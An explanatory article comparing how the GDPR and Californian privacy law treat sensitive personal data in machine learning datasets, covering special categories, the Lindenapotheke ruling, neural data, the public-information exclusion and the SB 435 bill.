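# Sensitive personal data in machine learning datasets under the GDPR and Californian law

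## Sensitive data and how they enter a training dataset

Sensitive personal data are facts about a person, such as their health, race, religion or sexual orientation, that privacy law treats more strictly than other personal information. Machine learning systems learn from large collections of examples, and such facts turn up in them whether or not the developer wanted them. Two laws govern much of what developers may then do. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, is the European Union's main law on personal data. The California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 (CCPA) covers the state where several of the largest AI companies have their headquarters.

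Article 9 of the GDPR lists "special categories" of data and forbids anyone to process them unless one of ten exceptions applies, so a developer needs an exception before using a person's medical information. The CCPA has its own list, called "sensitive personal information", but generally allows businesses to use this data after giving notice, and gives people the right to limit that use.

### Personal data, processing and controllers

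Article 4 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Suppose a cyclist, writing under a username on a public forum, mentions that she has ridden less since her diagnosis of multiple sclerosis. Her post probably qualifies even though she never gave her name. An online identifier can be enough, and so can a few details that together would let somebody identify her, such as her town, her club and the date of her last race. European law was once narrower. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention for the Protection of Individuals* (1981), a commentary on the first binding data protection treaty, included only people who could be easily identified and excluded identification by "very sophisticated methods".

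Processing means any operation on personal data, such as collecting, storing, sorting, altering or deleting it. A filter that scans the cyclist's post and discards it has processed it. The 1981 treaty excluded most collection from its definition of processing, but the GDPR lists collection first among its examples, so saving a copy of the forum page is regulated even before any training begins.

The controller is whoever decides why and how personal data is processed, and it carries most of the legal duties. A single forum post can have several controllers. The forum's operator is the controller for the forum, a company that copies the thread to build a dataset becomes a controller for its copy, and a second company that downloads the dataset to train a model becomes a controller too. A contractor who labels the posts on a client's instructions is a processor, with fewer duties.

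### Whom each law covers, and who enforces it

The GDPR applies to companies, public bodies, universities and charities. It covers organisations established in the EU, wherever their computers are, and organisations elsewhere if they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. It does not cover purely personal or household activity, and police work has separate rules. Each member state has an independent data protection authority. When a company operates across borders, the authority in the country of its main EU establishment normally leads. The European Data Protection Board, on which all the authorities sit, settles disputes between them. Breaking the rule on special categories can bring a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Individuals can also go to court for compensation.

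The CCPA has a smaller reach. It gives rights only to California residents and imposes duties only on for-profit businesses that operate in the state and meet at least one of three tests. The California Attorney General's *California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA)* guidance lists these as annual revenue above $25 million; buying, selling or sharing the personal information of 100,000 or more residents or households; and earning at least half of annual revenue from selling such information. The revenue threshold rises with inflation and has been $26.625 million since January 2025, according to the law firm Orrick's *California Privacy Protection Agency increases fines and penalties for 2025* (2024). Government bodies and many non-profits are exempt, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026). This matters for machine learning because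 universities and non-profits assemble some of the datasets that companies train on. The GDPR makes allowances for research but has no general exemption for universities or non-profits.

Personal information, the Californian near equivalent of personal data, is in some ways the broader term, since it includes information linked only to a household. Since the California Legislature's *AB 1008* (2024), the statute has also stated that personal information can exist in various formats, including AI systems that can output it. But the definition excludes information that a business reasonably believes the person lawfully made available to the general public. The cyclist wrote on an open forum, so a Californian business could argue that the CCPA doesn't cover her diagnosis. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 435* (2025) would have narrowed that exclusion, but a committee held the bill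 back in August 2026.

Two bodies enforce the CCPA: the state's Attorney General, who sues in court, and the California Privacy Protection Agency, which can impose fines itself. Individuals can sue only over certain data breaches. The maximum penalty is normally $2,663 per violation, and higher for intentional violations and those involving minors. This is small compared with the European figures, but it is multiplied by the number of violations. The agency announced in November that the car rental company Hertz is to pay $1.55 million (*Vehicle Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine*, 2026).

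The original CCPA of 2018 had no category of sensitive personal information. In November 2020, Californians approved Proposition 24, the California Privacy Rights Act (CPRA), which amended the CCPA to add that category and create the agency. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Consumer privacy* (2024) describes the result as an overhaul. From January 2023, people could have wrong information corrected and limit the use of their sensitive information. The CPRA's section on *Consumers’ Right to Limit Use of Sensitive Personal Information* lets a person tell a business to use such information only as needed for goods or services that "an average consumer" would reasonably expect, plus a few listed purposes such as security.

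### Where the sensitive list came from

European lawmakers disagreed from the start about whether a list of sensitive data made sense. In *Revisiting Sensitive Data*, a review for the Council of Europe, Simitis (1999) recalled that the Norwegians had tried to grade data by sensitivity and that French legislators had wanted to prohibit the use of some data outright. Germany and Austria rejected abstract categories because they thought the danger depended on the setting. A fact that is harmless in a doctor's file, for example, can be ruinous if it appears in an employer's.

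The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, chose a list in Convention 108, *Automatic Processing of Personal Data* (1981). Seven of its member states had general data protection laws by the time the convention opened for signature in January 1981. Article 6 covered data revealing racial origin, political opinions and religious or other beliefs, along with data on health, sexual life and criminal convictions. States could allow automatic processing of these data only if their own law provided appropriate safeguards. In their commentary, the drafters largely accepted the German position that harm generally depends on context, but wrote that processing a few exceptional categories of data is in itself likely to encroach on people's rights. States could extend the list.

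The drafters grouped these categories together because they feared discrimination and persecution. Governments, employers and neighbours had used such facts to single people out, and the drafters belonged to a generation that remembered how the German occupiers of the Netherlands had used population registers to find Jews. The modernised treaty, *Convention 108+*, makes the link explicit by requiring safeguards against risks, "notably a risk of discrimination", and the Council of Europe's commentary on it adds the risk of injury to a person's dignity or physical integrity.

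The 1981 list left out trade union membership. According to Simitis, the Scandinavian states in particular saw no need to include it where collective bargaining ran smoothly, while supporters replied that unionised workers elsewhere still suffered discrimination and that the remedy was to stop anyone from collecting data on membership. Article 8 of the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive included it. The directive also made the rule stricter. The convention had asked for safeguards, whereas the directive prohibited the processing of listed data, with exceptions. Because the directive bound every member state, Germany and Austria had to give up their approach.

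Simitis thought that a ban followed by "a virtually endless list of exceptions" was hardly a ban, and that sensitivity should instead serve as a warning that the ordinary rules might not be enough in a particular context. The EU kept the ban when it replaced the directive with the GDPR. It carried over the list of sensitive data and added genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and sexual orientation. It also moved criminal convictions from a separate paragraph of the directive's Article 8 to their own article.

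California adopted much of this list in 2020, including race, religion, union membership, health and sexual orientation, and added Social Security numbers, passwords to financial accounts, precise location and the contents of private messages. European lawmakers were worried about persecution. Proposition 24, the 2020 California measure, also mentions identity theft, which explains several of the additions. The legislature can amend the measure in ways that further its privacy purposes, and it added immigration status in 2023 and neural data (measurements of activity in the nervous system) in 2024.

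### From forum post to model

A dataset for machine learning passes through several stages, and the cyclist's post can pass through all of them.

The first step is collection, in which a program called a crawler follows links and saves the pages it finds, including the forum thread. Developers also license archives, export their own customer records and buy data from brokers, which are companies that trade in information about people with whom they have no direct relationship. All of this is collection under the CCPA, which defines the term to include buying, renting, receiving or merely accessing personal information.

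Software then filters the data, removing duplicates, spam and text in unwanted languages. It often also looks for strings with a recognisable format, such as email addresses and phone numbers. The cyclist's sentence contains no such string, so this search would miss it. A filter that deleted every page naming a disease would catch the sentence, but would also delete medical encyclopaedias.

People or other models then label some of the data, attaching tags for the system to learn from. One worker might label the post friendly or hostile. Another might label it "author has a chronic illness", which creates a new and much more searchable record of the same sensitive fact. Large language models learn mostly from unlabelled text, by predicting the next word, and developers use labelled or rated examples mainly in later rounds of training.

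During training, software runs through the examples and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to improve its predictions. One post among billions usually has little effect on the parameters. But sometimes a model retains a passage closely enough to reproduce it, which is called memorisation.

The developer then evaluates the model on examples held back from training. The post may be in this test set instead of the training set, and it is just as personal there. Some tests require sensitive data. To check whether a model works worse for disabled people, for example, an evaluator needs to know which people in the test set are disabled.

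Deployment, nominally the last stage, makes the finished model available to users. Users enter new text, which many developers store and use to build the next dataset.

### Four ways in

Developers can bring sensitive data into this process on purpose. A start-up that wants to detect early signs of multiple sclerosis will look for posts like the cyclist's, recruit patients or approach a hospital. Such a developer knows what it holds, and can ask for consent or work out which exception applies before it begins. A developer that buys data may know less about what it contains, and the people described will seldom have heard of the broker or the developer. The California Privacy Protection Agency warns in *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026) that brokered information can include reproductive health, sexual orientation, union membership and biometrics, and that it can reach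 developers of generative AI. Brokers registering in California must now disclose whether they shared data with such developers in the past year.

Sensitive data are perhaps far more often collected by accident than on purpose. A team building a general language model might crawl millions of forum pages for ordinary English and collect someone's medical diagnosis along with the discussion of gears and tyres. The wording of the GDPR's prohibition does not exempt accidental collection. A change now under negotiation in the EU, part of the European Commission's Digital Omnibus package of November 2025, would exempt some of it.

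A reader or a model can also infer sensitive facts that the data never state. If the cyclist never names her illness but mentions an infusion of ocrelizumab every six months and trouble riding in the heat, a knowledgeable reader or a capable model could work out that she has multiple sclerosis, which the drug treats. Californian law defines inference broadly, as deriving information, assumptions or conclusions from any other source of information, and counts inferences that build a profile of someone as personal information. An inferred fact may first appear when someone labels the post or when a user questions the finished model, which is too late for the developer to filter it out at collection.

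Finally, users type sensitive facts into chatbots. The cyclist pastes her draft into one and asks for a less gloomy version. The provider now has her diagnosis, perhaps alongside her email address and payment details, and if it trains on conversations, the diagnosis can enter the next model's training data. Because she is a customer, the provider can notify her and offer a setting that keeps her chats out of training. It can't do this for her sister, whose depression she describes in her next message.

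The same words can enter a dataset by more than one of these routes, and the law does not always treat the copies alike. Under the CCPA as of December 2026, the cyclist can ask the chatbot's provider to delete what she typed, but the provider need not delete a record of her illness that it bought from a broker, because the right to delete covers only information collected from the consumer. A statute signed in September removes that distinction from 1 January 2027 (California Privacy Protection Agency, *California Expands Privacy Protections by Strengthening Deletion Rights*, 2026). It also lets businesses keep a suppression list so that they do not reacquire deleted information the next time they buy data.

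## Which data are special categories under the GDPR

Article 9(1) of the GDPR sets out a closed list of special categories. It covers data on racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, health, sex life and sexual orientation, as well as genetic data and biometric data used to identify a person uniquely. A developer that holds some other private fact about a person, such as a debt or a failed exam, must follow the GDPR's ordinary rules but does not need an Article 9 exception.

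Of these items, Article 4 defines only genetic data, biometric data and data concerning health. For the others, developers have to rely on the ordinary meaning of the words, the recitals and the judgments of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). The recitals are numbered paragraphs at the front of the regulation that guide its interpretation but are not binding. The CJEU answers questions from national courts about what EU law means, and its answers bind other courts that face the same issue.

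### The list, item by item

To monitor equal opportunities, employers sometimes ask job applicants for their ethnic group. If an employer later uses those applications to train a model that ranks candidates, the applicants' answers are data revealing racial or ethnic origin. Under recital 51, the regulation's use of the word "racial" does not mean that the EU accepts theories of separate human races.

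Data revealing political opinions are common in research on online debate. A team might collect posts about a referendum and label each one with the side its author took. Under Recital 56, political parties may be permitted to compile data on people's political opinions during elections, if a country's democratic system requires it and there are safeguards. The GDPR has no similar recital for companies that want to train a model on such data.

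An archive of a forum for people who have left a strict religious community shows what its members once believed and often what they believe now. Philosophical beliefs are harder to identify because the GDPR does not define them. Pacifism clearly qualifies and loyalty to a football club presumably does not, but the status of many other beliefs is unclear.

The GDPR's trade union category covers only membership. Payroll records that show union dues deducted from a worker's wages reveal membership, and an employer might well use those records in a model that predicts who will resign. A worker's opinion of a strike falls outside this category, but it may count as a political opinion, which is also a special category.

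The GDPR doesn't define sex life or sexual orientation. A dating service that trains a matching model on its users' profiles will usually hold each user's gender and the gender of the partners they want, which together reveal the user's orientation.

Genetic data, under Article 4(13), are personal data about inherited or acquired genetic characteristics that give unique information about a person's physiology or health. They come "in particular" from the analysis of a biological sample. Recital 34 mentions analysis of chromosomes, DNA and RNA, and any other analysis that yields equivalent information. Acquired characteristics include mutations that arise during life, such as those in a tumour. If a laboratory collects tumour sequences linked to patient codes to train a model that predicts how patients will respond to a drug, those sequences are therefore genetic data. They are also health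 data, which under recital 35 include information from testing a bodily substance.

Article 4(15) defines data concerning health as personal data related to someone's physical or mental health, including the provision of care, that reveal information about their health status. Under Recital 35, this includes past, present and future health, disability, the risk of a disease, and the details people supply when they register for treatment. The source of the data does not matter, so the cyclist's remark about her multiple sclerosis counts even though it appears on a bicycle forum. A clinic's appointment log also counts, even if it contains no diagnoses, so a developer that trains a model on the log to predict missed appointments is using health data.

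Recital 54 defines "public health" much more broadly than health data, including health spending and access to care. That definition applies to one of the exceptions and does not enlarge the category of health data. Under the same recital, processing for public health should not lead to employers, insurers or banks using the data for their own purposes. For example, an insurer should not train a pricing model on infection records that a health ministry gathered during an epidemic.

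### Photographs and biometric data

Biometric data are a special category under Article 9(1) only when someone processes them to identify a person uniquely. Article 4(14) defines them as personal data that result from "specific technical processing" of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics and that allow or confirm that person's unique identification. It gives facial images and fingerprint data as examples. Article 9(1) sets no condition about purpose for health data, so its ban covers a diagnosis whatever the developer wants it for.

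An ordinary photograph usually meets neither condition. Suppose a company collects 50,000 street photographs to train software that spots bicycles. Many of the pictures show faces, and those pictures are personal data if somebody could identify the people in them. Under recital 51, however, photographs count as biometric data only when someone processes them by a specific technical means that allows unique identification or authentication. If the company then uses face recognition software to convert each face in the same pictures into a string of numbers, so that it can find every picture of the same man, those numbers are biometric data and the ban applies.

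A photograph that is not biometric data can still be sensitive for another reason. For example, a picture of a woman using a wheelchair at a political party conference may reveal something about her health and her politics to a viewer without any software analysis.

### "Revealing" and "concerning"

Article 9(1) covers data "revealing" a person's race, politics, beliefs or union membership, and data "concerning" their health, sex life or sexual orientation. This difference in wording goes back to the Council of Europe's convention of 1981.

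"Revealing" is plainly a wider word than "concerning". A list of donors to a mosque reveals religion even if it has no column headed "religion". "Concerning" suggests a closer link, in which the record is about a person's health and does not merely allow someone to infer something about it. If lawyers took this difference at face value, some results would be odd. A supermarket's record of halal orders might be special category data because it reveals belief, while its record of gluten-free orders would not be, because it concerns only groceries.

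Article 4(15) defines data concerning health as data that "reveal" a person's health status, which removes most of the difference between "concerning" and "revealing" for health data. The definition doesn't cover sex life or sexual orientation, but the CJEU has read Article 9 broadly since 2022. The German law firm Härting summarises the court's position as covering data that disclose any listed attribute indirectly. A developer would therefore be unwise to rely on the narrower sense of "concerning".

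The GDPR lists genetic data as a special category without requiring that they reveal or concern anything in particular. A genome sequence linked to a named person is therefore covered even if nobody has yet found anything of medical interest in it.

### What the list leaves out

Bank details, location, identity numbers, gender and age are not special categories. Trade union membership is, although many people would regard their bank details as more private. Article 4(1) mentions identification numbers and location data, but only as examples of ordinary identifiers. The drafters knew that such data could harm people, since recital 75 lists identity theft, fraud and financial loss among the risks of processing, but they left these risks to the GDPR's general duties.

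The GDPR's general duties still give some protection to personal data outside the special categories. A developer that trains a fraud detector on bank transactions, for example, needs a legal basis under Article 6, must limit the data to what is necessary and must keep them secure. A few kinds of data outside the special categories also have their own rules. Article 87 lets member states set conditions for processing national identity numbers. Under Article 8, an online service that relies on a child's consent needs a parent's authorisation if the child is under 16, though member states can lower that age to no less than 13.

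Two very similar pieces of information can be classified differently. A passport number is not special category data, but a number that a health service assigns to identify a patient is health data under recital 35. A record of gender-affirming surgery is also special category data, although gender itself is not. A bank balance reveals none of the listed attributes, but a bank statement may reveal trade union membership by showing a monthly payment to a union. A developer therefore can't rely on column names alone to identify special category data in a dataset.

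### Criminal convictions and national rules

Article 10 allows the processing of data on criminal convictions, offences and related security measures only under the control of an official authority, or when EU or national law authorises it and provides appropriate safeguards. Anyone who processes this data also needs a legal basis under Article 6. Only an official authority may keep a comprehensive register of convictions.

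Article 10 is stricter than Article 9 in one respect, because it has no exception for explicit consent or for data that people have made public themselves. A company can therefore rely on tenants' consent to train a tenant-screening model on their criminal records only if national law allows it.

Article 10 covers data about criminal offences, but not about every kind of punishment. In July 2026 the CJEU ruled on four athletes whom Austrian anti-doping bodies had banned from competition, and who objected to the publication of their names online. One of their arguments was that the bans were criminal-offence data. According to the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-474/24* (2026), a press summary, the judges rejected this because doping rules apply only to athletes, much as disciplinary rules bind only the members of a particular group. By that reasoning, Article 10 would probably not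 cover a dataset of disciplinary rulings against lawyers or doctors. It would cover criminal judgments that name the defendants, which developers of legal software often want to collect.

The GDPR also leaves part of the law on sensitive data to the member states. Article 9(4) lets them keep or introduce further conditions, including limits, but only for genetic, biometric and health data. Under Recital 53, these conditions should not hamper the free flow of data within the EU when they apply to cross-border processing. Even so, a consortium that trains a model on scans from hospitals in three countries may face three sets of conditions. Under Article 9(2)(a), a state may also decide that consent cannot lift the ban on processing some data. Several of the other exceptions, including those for public health and research, need a basis in EU or national law, so a project may be lawful in one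 country but lack a legal basis in another.

### The Lindenapotheke judgment

The leading case on the breadth of health data began as a dispute between two German pharmacists. One of them, the owner of the Lindenapotheke pharmacy, had been selling medicines through Amazon's marketplace since 2017. In Germany only pharmacies may sell these medicines, though many are available without a prescription. Customers entered their name, a delivery address and details identifying the medicine. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) describes a parallel case in which Amazon stored the customer's data and passed the order to the pharmacist, who approved it and shipped the goods. Customers could not give consent at any step of the process.

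The rival pharmacist sued under the German law on unfair competition, arguing that the orders contained health data and that the seller had no right to process them without the customers' consent. The rival won at first instance and on appeal. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the CJEU whether competitors could bring such a case, and whether the orders were health data even when the medicine needed no prescription.

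There was a respectable argument that the purchase data were not health data, since someone who buys a cold remedy may be healthy and buying it for later or for someone else. Advocate General Szpunar, whose role is to give the CJEU independent advice before it rules, took this view in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2024). He addressed the health data question first because, if the answer was no, the unfair competition claim would fail and the Court would not need to decide who could sue. As Härting explains, he wanted the Court to look at the content of the data and all the circumstances, and to ask whether they supported a conclusion about the customer's health with a certain degree of certainty.

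The Court set a lower threshold. According to the CJEU's October 2024 press summary, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-21/23*, an order links an identifiable person to a medicine and therefore to whatever the medicine treats. It is enough that somebody who sees the order can learn about a person's health through "an intellectual operation involving comparison or deduction", even if the customer is only probably the patient or the medicine is for someone else. The judges also refused to treat prescription and non-prescription medicines differently, because they thought this would undercut the GDPR's aim of a high level of protection.

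The case went back to Germany, where the Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof) dismissed the seller's appeal in its final judgment, *Arzneimittelbestelldaten II* (March 2025). The court ruled that processing the orders without explicit consent had been unlawful. It also ruled that the rival was entitled to sue, since the CJEU had held that the GDPR does not stop national law from giving competitors that right. In Germany at least, a company that trains a model on health data without an applicable exception may therefore face a competitor's lawsuit before a regulator acts.

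### Purchase records as training data

Online shops use order histories to train systems that recommend products, forecast demand and detect fraud. After *Lindenapotheke*, every row that shows an identifiable customer ordering a pharmacy-only medicine is health data, even if the medicine was for the customer's child or parent. If a shop obtained explicit consent only to fill the order, it cannot rely on that consent to train a model, because Article 9(2)(a) ties consent to specified purposes.

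The record is still special category data if the shop replaces the customer's name with an account number, because the shop can connect the number to a person. The GDPR does not apply to weekly sales totals that nobody can trace to an individual, and these may be enough for a model that forecasts demand for cough syrup. However, the shop processes health data when it calculates the totals, so it needs an exception for that step.

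The ruling's reach beyond medicines is less clear. Härting thinks it extends a long way, to purchases such as gluten-free food, glasses and a politician's biography, each of which might reveal something about the buyer's health or politics. If that is right, almost every general retailer's order history contains special category data. The firm also sees a perverse effect, because a seller who needs consent from the person taking the medicine would have to ask the customer who that person is, and would end up with more data than before. Fiorentini (2024), in *GDPR Meets Unfair Competition Law*, calls the link between customer and medicine weak, and worries that the Court's approach may deter businesses excessively.

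These concerns are reasonable, but the CJEU has not yet gone as far as Härting's examples. Medicines have recognised therapeutic uses, whereas many people eat gluten-free biscuits for no medical reason. The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2026), the full ruling in the Austrian doping case, repeats the test from *Lindenapotheke* but applies it more sparingly. A notice that an athlete broke the doping rules is not, in principle, health data. Naming the banned substance in the athlete's body generally does not make it health data either, but may do so in combination with other information, for instance if the athlete took the substance for a particular medical condition and never applied for permission to use it as a treatment.

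The judges did not explain why the name of a medicine a customer orders is enough to count as health data, while the name of a substance found in an athlete's body generally is not. A plausible reason is that people mostly buy medicines to treat something, while athletes mostly take banned substances to win. If so, the classification depends on how strongly a product indicates a state of health, and a retailer should be far more careful with blood glucose test strips than with gluten-free biscuits. But the CJEU has not said how probable the deduction must be. A retailer that wants to train a model on its full order history must therefore go through its catalogue, decide which products are too revealing, and be ready to defend the choice.

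## Which data are sensitive under Californian law

Section 1798.140(ae) of the California Civil Code lists the kinds of personal information that count as sensitive. It leaves out political opinions, which Article 9 of the GDPR covers, and includes several items that the GDPR treats as ordinary personal data, such as passport numbers. Developers who scrape the web can often ignore the list, because the CCPA does not protect publicly available information.

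### The items on the list

The current list, as reprinted in a 2026 California Legislature bill, begins with Social Security, driver's license, state identity card and passport numbers. It then includes account log-ins and bank or card numbers, but only in combination with any password or code needed to access the account. A table of card numbers for training a fraud detector is therefore sensitive personal information only if it also contains the security codes.

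Precise geolocation means data derived from a device that a business uses, or intends to use, to locate someone within an area no larger than a circle with a radius of 1,850 feet (564 metres), which is about one square kilometre. Coordinates from a phone usually qualify. A home address typed into a form probably does not, because it comes from the customer and not the device. The condition about use matters for image datasets, since phones often store coordinates in their photographs. A company that trains an object detector on such photographs and ignores the coordinates could argue that it isn't locating anyone. The California Privacy Protection Agency warns in its regulations that precise location can also reveal other sensitive facts, such as a person's health from visits to a clinic.

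The list also covers information that reveals someone's racial or ethnic origin, religious or philosophical beliefs, union membership, and citizenship or immigration status. It omits political opinions, so a Californian company can label forum posts by the party each author supports without creating sensitive personal information, as long as the labels reveal nothing on the list.

The contents of mail, email and text messages are sensitive whatever they discuss, unless the business is the intended recipient. An email provider that trains a reply-suggestion tool on its customers' correspondence is therefore using sensitive personal information. The exception covers a shop that trains a support bot on complaints customers emailed to it, although those complaints may be sensitive for other reasons. The exception probably also covers a chatbot provider that trains on what users type, since they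 are writing to the provider's own service. It is less clear whether the exception applies when a user pastes in an email from a friend, because the friend was writing to the user.

Californian law lists genetic data as sensitive but doesn't define them. Biometric information is sensitive only when a business processes it to uniquely identify someone, much as under the GDPR.

For health, sex life and sexual orientation, the statute covers only information that is "collected and analyzed" concerning those subjects, and it does not define analysis. A start-up that searches forum posts for early signs of multiple sclerosis analyses health information. A company that trains a general language model on the same posts could argue that it analyses only the language. A developer that runs a classifier over the posts to find and delete diagnoses has a weaker argument, because the classifier examines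 them for health information. Article 9 of the GDPR has no such condition. Under the *Lindenapotheke* judgment, an order for a medicine is health data even if the shop never analyses it.

### Additions since 2020

*Assembly Bill No. 947*, approved in October 2023, added citizenship and immigration status to California's list of sensitive data. The GDPR has no equivalent category, and a person's nationality does not necessarily reveal their ethnic origin, which the GDPR does treat as sensitive.

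A year later, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1223* (2024) added neural data, effective January 2025. The statute defines neural data as information that is "generated by measuring the activity of a consumer's central or peripheral ..." and "is not inferred from nonneural information". Readings from a headset that records electrical activity in the brain are one example.

Without the second condition, the category would have no clear boundary. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained in its analysis of the bill that everything people do arises from activity in their nervous systems. A log of someone's typing speed is, in a sense, evidence of what their nerves were doing, and if such evidence counted, nearly all behavioural data would be neural data.

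The condition also excludes behavioural and physiological data, even if they could be used to infer someone's mental state, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *California Revises CCPA to Cover Neural Data*. A company that estimates workers' stress from their heart rate is therefore not using neural data, as it would be with a brain-reading headset, though the heart rate may count as health information. Colorado's definition, which Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) quotes, has no such exclusion but covers only data that a device can process or help to process. Wristbands that read electrical signals in the forearm to control a computer are harder to classify in California, because a developer could describe the readings either as a measurement of the peripheral nervous system or as muscle data from which software infers what the nerves did.

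The California Privacy Protection Agency made the most recent addition. Its current regulations, in force since 1 January 2026, treat all personal information about a consumer as sensitive if a business actually knows the consumer is under 16. A business that wilfully disregards a consumer's age counts as knowing it. The statute's own list has no such category, but the CCPA lets the agency add categories by regulation. The agency explains in its guide for businesses, *7 Things to Know Before 2026 CCPA Updates Take Effect*, that the right to limit may now apply to these data.

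This category depends on the person's age, not the subject of the information. If a homework app knows that a user is 14, her algebra answers count as sensitive data, just as her medical history does. Developers that crawl the web rarely know anyone's age, so the rule will mostly affect companies whose user accounts include birth dates.

A 2026 bill, AB 1542, would have banned businesses from selling sensitive personal information to third parties or sharing it with them. Governor Newsom vetoed it, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Legislation* (2026).

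### Publicly available information

If an item on the list is publicly available, the CCPA does not treat it as sensitive personal information, or even as personal information. People therefore have no right under the CCPA to see it, delete it or limit its use.

*SB 435 (Wahab)* (2026), an analysis by staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, traces how this exclusion widened. The CCPA of 2018 excluded only government records, and only if a business used them for a purpose compatible with the one for which the government kept them. The legislature dropped the purpose condition in 2019, and Proposition 24 widened the exclusion further in 2020.

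The statute now treats information as publicly available if it meets any one of these descriptions:

- Federal, state or local government records lawfully make it available.
- A business has "a reasonable basis to believe" that the consumer, or widely distributed media, lawfully made it available to the general public.
- It comes from someone to whom the consumer disclosed it, and the consumer did not restrict it to a specific audience.

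The CCPA separately excludes lawfully obtained, truthful information that is a matter of public concern.

The description covering people's own public posts matters most for scraped datasets. It probably lets a developer copy the cyclist's forum post and train on it without any obligations to her under the CCPA. The same goes for a patient's blog or a newspaper interview in which someone discusses their faith. The GDPR has no such exclusion, so it still covers personal data after someone publishes them.

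The exclusion for publicly available information does not cover all scraped data. If a hacker posts a clinic's patient list online, the list has not been lawfully made available, and a developer who knows where the file came from can't reasonably believe otherwise. The exclusion also does not cover biometric information that a business collects without the consumer's knowledge. A company that scrapes portraits and turns them into faceprints without people's knowledge therefore cannot rely on the portraits having been public.

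Posts about other people are more difficult. Suppose the cyclist told her sister about the diagnosis without asking her to keep it quiet, and the sister mentioned it on an open page. The cyclist published nothing, but she disclosed the information to the person who did, and she set no limit on the audience. In *SB 435 (Wahab) Defending Californians’ Privacy Act* (2026), a letter to the legislature, Consumer Reports argued that the CCPA's wording could make anything a person tells a single company count as public, unless the person instructs the company not to pass it on. Consumer Reports considers that reading inconsistent with the law's purpose. A court would probably hesitate to adopt it, since the right to stop a business from selling customer records would mean little if most of those records counted as public.

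### SB 435

Senator Aisha Wahab tried twice to narrow the exclusion, with two quite different versions of SB 435. According to LegiPlex, the bill began in February 2025 as a proposal on emergency plans in residential care facilities. The Senate passed it by 39 votes to none before it became a privacy bill, so senators were not voting on the privacy changes.

In June 2025 Wahab replaced the text with a proposal to end the exclusion for all sensitive personal information. The cyclist could then have asked a developer to limit its use of her diagnosis even though she had posted it herself. Business groups objected that the bill might violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. They also argued that it would harm privacy, because companies would have to work out whom each piece of public data described to tell whether it was sensitive. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer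 Protection's *SB 435 (Wahab)* (2025), the staff analysis of this version, responded that the CCPA already exempts deidentified data and that consumers would still have to make a request. The objection about identifying people has some merit for web text, which developers do not normally sort by author, but the CCPA does not require businesses to link data to people if they do not ordinarily keep it in that form. LegiScan's *CA SB435* records that the committee voted seven to five in favour in July 2025, with three members absent. This was one vote short of a majority of the 15 members, and the bill failed.

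The June 2026 version was much narrower. It would have deleted the words "a business has a reasonable basis to believe", so information would count as public only if the consumer or the media had actually made it public. It would also have deleted the description covering information that a consumer disclosed to someone else. In its 2026 analysis, the committee describes this as a return towards the original CCPA, but the bill would still have excluded people's own public posts, which the original did not. Most scraped text would have stayed outside the CCPA. The bill would have had more effect on posts like the sister's and on pages that a developer wrongly took to be public.

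Supporters and opponents disagreed most about honest mistakes. Mahoney (2026), in *Legislative Update and Authorization of Agency Positions on Pending Legislation*, recommended that the privacy agency support the bill. She argued that whether someone has made information public is a question of fact, and that the current wording lets businesses escape their duties "simply by asserting a belief". That overstates the problem, because the statute requires a reasonable basis for the belief. The business groups replied that companies would become liable for facts they could not know, such as an agency's failure to redact a record properly before releasing it. The risk would be acute for a developer with billions of scraped pages, since it cannot investigate how each page came to be online. But the person in the record is even less likely to discover the error.

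The privacy committee approved the new version by nine votes to six on 23 June 2026. The Assembly Appropriations Committee held it back on 13 August, and the legislative session closed at the end of that month, so any further attempt will need a new bill.

### Eight items under both laws

The comparison below assumes that each item is about an identifiable Californian or European and that a company covered by the relevant law holds it. Only the religious post is public.

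| Item | GDPR special category? | Sensitive under the CCPA? | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political opinion | Yes | No, but it is personal information | The European list grew out of fears of persecution. California left this item out. |
| Passport number | No | Yes | California also wanted to prevent identity theft. The GDPR leaves that risk to its general duties. |
| Precise location from a phone | Not in itself, but visits to a clinic or mosque may reveal health or religion | Yes, if a business uses it to locate someone within the 1,850-foot radius | California protects the location itself. The GDPR protects what the location reveals. |
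| Private email | Only if it contains or reveals listed facts | Yes, unless the business is the intended recipient | California protects the channel, so the subject of the message does not matter. |
| Diagnosis in a customer's file | Yes | Yes, if the business collected and analysed it as health information | The GDPR does not require any analysis. |
| Public post about the author's religion | Yes, though an exception may allow its use | No, and it is usually not personal information either | Publication takes information outside the CCPA. Under the GDPR it can only help to lift the ban. |
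| Brain recording from a gaming headset | Only if it reveals health or another listed fact, or identifies the user biometrically | Yes | California added neural data in 2024. The GDPR has no such category. |
| Reading history of a 14-year-old | Not in itself, but some titles may reveal listed facts | Yes, if the business knows the reader's age or wilfully disregards it | California's regulations cover everything about a child under 16. The GDPR protects children through other rules. |

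## Sensitive facts inferred from ordinary data

A model can infer a person's illness, faith or sexual orientation from what they buy, write or click, even if the dataset contains no medical, religious or sexual information. The CJEU treats such ordinary data as special category data if someone can deduce a fact in one of those categories from it, whatever the controller intends. In California, it matters more whether the business is trying to infer something about the person.

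### How models infer sensitive facts

Models infer sensitive facts from correlations in ordinary data. The cyclist's infusions and trouble with heat point to multiple sclerosis because people with the illness mention them more often than others do. Each mention raises the probability only slightly, since many healthy cyclists complain about hot weather, but several together may leave little doubt. The model learns which details matter without anyone specifying them. In a segregated city, a lending model can likewise infer ethnicity from postcodes, making the postcode a proxy for ethnicity.

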